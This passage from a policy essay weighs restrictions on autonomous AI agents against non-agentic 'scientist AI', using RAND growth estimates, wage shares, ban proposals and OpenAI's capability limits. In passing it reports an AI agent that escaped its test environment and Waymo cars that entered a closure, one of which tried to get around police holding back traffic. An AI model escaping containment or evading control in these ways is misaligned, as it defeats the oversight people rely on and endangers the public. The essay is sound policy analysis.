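The tools in RAND's model are weak, and a scientist AI might be much better. The modeled tools speed up research but do nothing directly for workers outside it, such as nurses, builders and accountants, who make up most of the workforce. Yet Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% in a range of occupations. If they made every worker 14% more productive, the economy would eventually be about 14% larger, more than four times the gain in Tool World.

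Better research tools would help too. Let m be the factor by which tools multiply each researcher's output. If A starts at 1 and the number of researchers grows by 2.4% a year, as in Sytsma's calibration, the research equation gives approximately

A in 2045 = (1 + 0.127m)^1.82

Without tools, m is 1 and A grows by about 1.1% a year, which matches Sytsma's baseline. The next table assumes investment keeps up, so that the economy grows in proportion to A.

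| Researchers' output with tools | Size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.1 |
| 1.9 times, the most RAND allows | 1.2 |
| 3 times | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.6 |

This favors tools, because the full simulations find an average gain of only 3%, compared with 10% in the table's first row. Still, tools would have to make researchers about four times as productive to match Agent World's median growth, and about ten times as productive to match its average size in 2045.

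By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up is possible only if the work that people still do took up no more than a quarter of the original time. For a tenfold speed-up, the limit is a tenth. Mathematicians with an excellent scientist AI might achieve a tenfold speed-up, but biologists who have to wait for cells to grow could not, however intelligent the AI.

A law can restrict agents even if tools don't match them. Tools that tripled researchers' output would provide about 60% of what agents add in the median case, whereas RAND's own tools provide about 4%. The case for restricting agents therefore depends heavily on how good the tools are.

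### Who gets the gains

The RAND report has no results for wages or for how people would divide the gains. But its production equation implies that if employers pay for labour according to what it adds to output, labour as a whole receives 65% of income, and people receive a part of that in proportion to the work they do.

If agents do nine-tenths of the work, people earn 6.5% of all income. The economy is then 3.68 times the size it would be without AI, so total wages equal 0.24 times the income of the economy without AI. In Tool World they equal 0.67 times that income, so total wages are almost two-thirds lower with agents.

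Taxes or shares in AI companies could make up the difference, and Sytsma notes that the outcome depends on how societies distribute the wealth. But people who live on wages could prefer Tool World even if they don't worry about an AI takeover, which might make restrictions on agents more popular than one would expect from the growth figures.

### The share of the benefits that is enough

Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on rules if people can get many of AI's benefits safely. The argument works by shrinking the sacrifice. Let B be the benefit that agents would bring, s the share of it that a scientist AI can supply, and D the value of the harm that a ban would prevent. The ban is worthwhile if the lost benefit is no more than the prevented harm, or

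s ≥ 1 − D / B

If agents would bring each person $1,000 a year and cause $400 of harm, a scientist AI has to supply 60% of the benefit.

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, want governments to make this kind of trade. Tegmark's position, as Sytsma summarises it, is that controllable tools can bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risks of unbounded general AI. Aguirre would bar AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people all at once, and would have developers build powerful, trustworthy tools instead. His precedents include the limits governments have placed on nuclear technology and human genetic engineering.

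Under Aguirre's wording, a scientist AI could be general and smarter than people without being restricted, because it isn't autonomous.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and in return kept access to nuclear power and medicine. These civilian benefits made the restriction easier to accept, and Bengio hopes the benefits of non-agentic AI will do the same for restrictions on agents. But the equipment that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and inspectors have spent decades on that problem. A short program can likewise turn a capable predictor into an agent, and the program is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

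Gwern's economic objection, that agents outcompete tools, applies less directly here because a ban removes the competition. But the same advantage makes the ban harder to enforce, since the more valuable agents are, the more people gain by breaking the law.

### Rivals who keep their agents

Suppose five countries of equal size each cause a fifth of the harm from agents, and that harm crosses borders. If all five ban agents, each avoids the full $400 of harm per person, and a scientist AI that supplies 60% of the agents' benefit is good enough. If one country bans them alone, it avoids only $80 of harm per person but gives up its own agents, so its scientist AI has to supply 92%. If falling behind its rivals makes each dollar of lost benefit twice as damaging, the requirement rises to 96%.

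A non-agentic AI would need at least frontier parity to supply that much of what the best agents do across a whole economy. In freelance work, even perfect advice wouldn't be enough, because someone would still have to do the work, such as drawing the animations. Task sufficiency is therefore a reasonable standard if countries keep to an agreement restricting agents, but not for a country acting alone.

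RAND's model has only one economy, so it can't show how such a contest would go, but it does give some idea of the temptation. In the median simulation, bringing forward by a year the point at which agents can replicate is worth about 60% of a year's output. A government that suspected its rivals of cheating would find a gain of that size hard to ignore.

Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

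### A ban that would also catch the scientist AI

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would restrict agents far more than any current American law. According to their summary, the bill would prohibit any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency set rules for it.

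The bill would also ban "precursors" to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six traits and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. They include the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors say that today's models have both of these traits, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems.

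None of these tests depends on whether a system pursues goals. The table applies them to four kinds of scientist AI. Its conclusions are judgements, since no court or agency has interpreted the text.

| System | Would the bill ban it? |
|---|---|
| A predictor of protein shapes | Almost certainly not, because it does one thing |
| A medical adviser made from a general open-weight model | Possibly, because someone could easily restore the model's other abilities |
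| A guardrail for frontier agents | Probably, if it knows enough about hacking and AI research to judge experts in both |
| A Scientist AI at frontier parity | Yes, because it would match people across many fields and speed up AI research |

The last verdict is a problem for Bengio because one of his three intended uses is research into building superintelligent AI safely. A system good at this would probably accelerate other AI research too. The bill would create a market for non-agentic AI by removing agents, but it would also ban the version most able to replace them.

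A legal ceiling on general ability would change the cheap-entry argument considerably. No one could legally offer more than task sufficiency, so the leading companies could not stay ahead by building more capable general models, and a small developer could compete by making good narrow tools.

A law could instead define what it bans by autonomy, as Aguirre's proposal partly does. The Scientist AI would then be legal, but so would its predictor, which could serve as the main component of a banned agent. The clause about easy modification closes that loophole, but it would ban the predictor too. A better compromise might be a licence requiring the developer to keep the predictor on its own servers and refuse suspicious queries. The bill could accommodate a similar arrangement for systems below its ceiling, since advanced systems would need federal approval before release.

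Bengio's position is less absolute than the September bill. He, Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (quoted in a draft of an earlier Sanders bill; Senate Legislative Counsel, 2026). The September bill's ban would be permanent, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), so a safety proof from LawZero could not lift it.

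The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) objects that the bill would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress, productivity and lower costs for families. A scientist AI would address about half of this objection, because it could supply much of the medicine and science, where people want explanations and predictions. But the lower costs come mostly from machines doing work that people are now paid to do, and a system that only gives advice can't replace much of that work.

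Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and thinks it might attract some Republican votes. Office and shopping agents would presumably stay legal under that bill, so it would do little to displace agents outside AI research. It could still restrict a Scientist AI that helped design better AI.

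### Limits on intelligence instead of agency

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

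They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for all models.

This could put a scientist AI at a disadvantage. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure covers only the first stage of training and ignores reinforcement learning. A limit based on it could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Suppose LawZero and an agent company both reach the limit. The agent company can keep improving its model by rewarding it for completed tasks, which Bengio's design rules out. A rule meant to slow down dangerous AI would hold back LawZero's predictor more than the agent.

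The floor might not apply to a Scientist AI in the same way. LawZero plans to train the model on rewritten text and have it predict whether statements are true, so its score on ordinary text might be a poor measure of its ability. Regulators would need a different measure, or they would leave a gap that other developers could use.

The requirement for safeguards could help LawZero. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If a Scientist AI gave honest explanations, and its builders could show that it had no hidden goals, it might qualify for a higher limit than any agent. It could then be more capable than every legal agent, an advantage LawZero is unlikely to gain in an open race, however much money it has.

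A fixed limit would also help a small developer catch up. Once the limit had lasted longer than the developer's capability lag, the developer could afford a predictor as good as the leading companies'. But OpenAI wants the limits to evolve, and the developer would have to catch up again after each increase.

Agents below the limit would remain legal. OpenAI's proposal restricts intelligence but not goals or affordances, which is almost the reverse of Bengio's approach. The proposal might make the world safer without reducing the demand for agents.

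### The freeway ban on Waymo

California has already removed one kind of agent from part of its market. On 11 November 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, though its cars kept running on city streets.

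Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it publishes comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An overall average can't show how many injuries a freeway-only ban will cause or prevent. But a good average record evidently doesn't prevent a ban when police see an agent do something alarming.

Passengers who need the freeway can go back to human drivers, most of whom already have a navigation app to advise them. The state's rule was tolerable without a scientist AI or any other new AI system to replace the driverless cars, because millions of Californians can drive.

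The same ban would be much more disruptive in thirty years if few people still knew how to drive on a freeway. A scientist AI can therefore indirectly help rules displace agents. If doctors, designers and researchers use advisers instead of agents, they keep doing the work themselves, and a government that later wants to restrict agents will still have people who can take over the agents' work.
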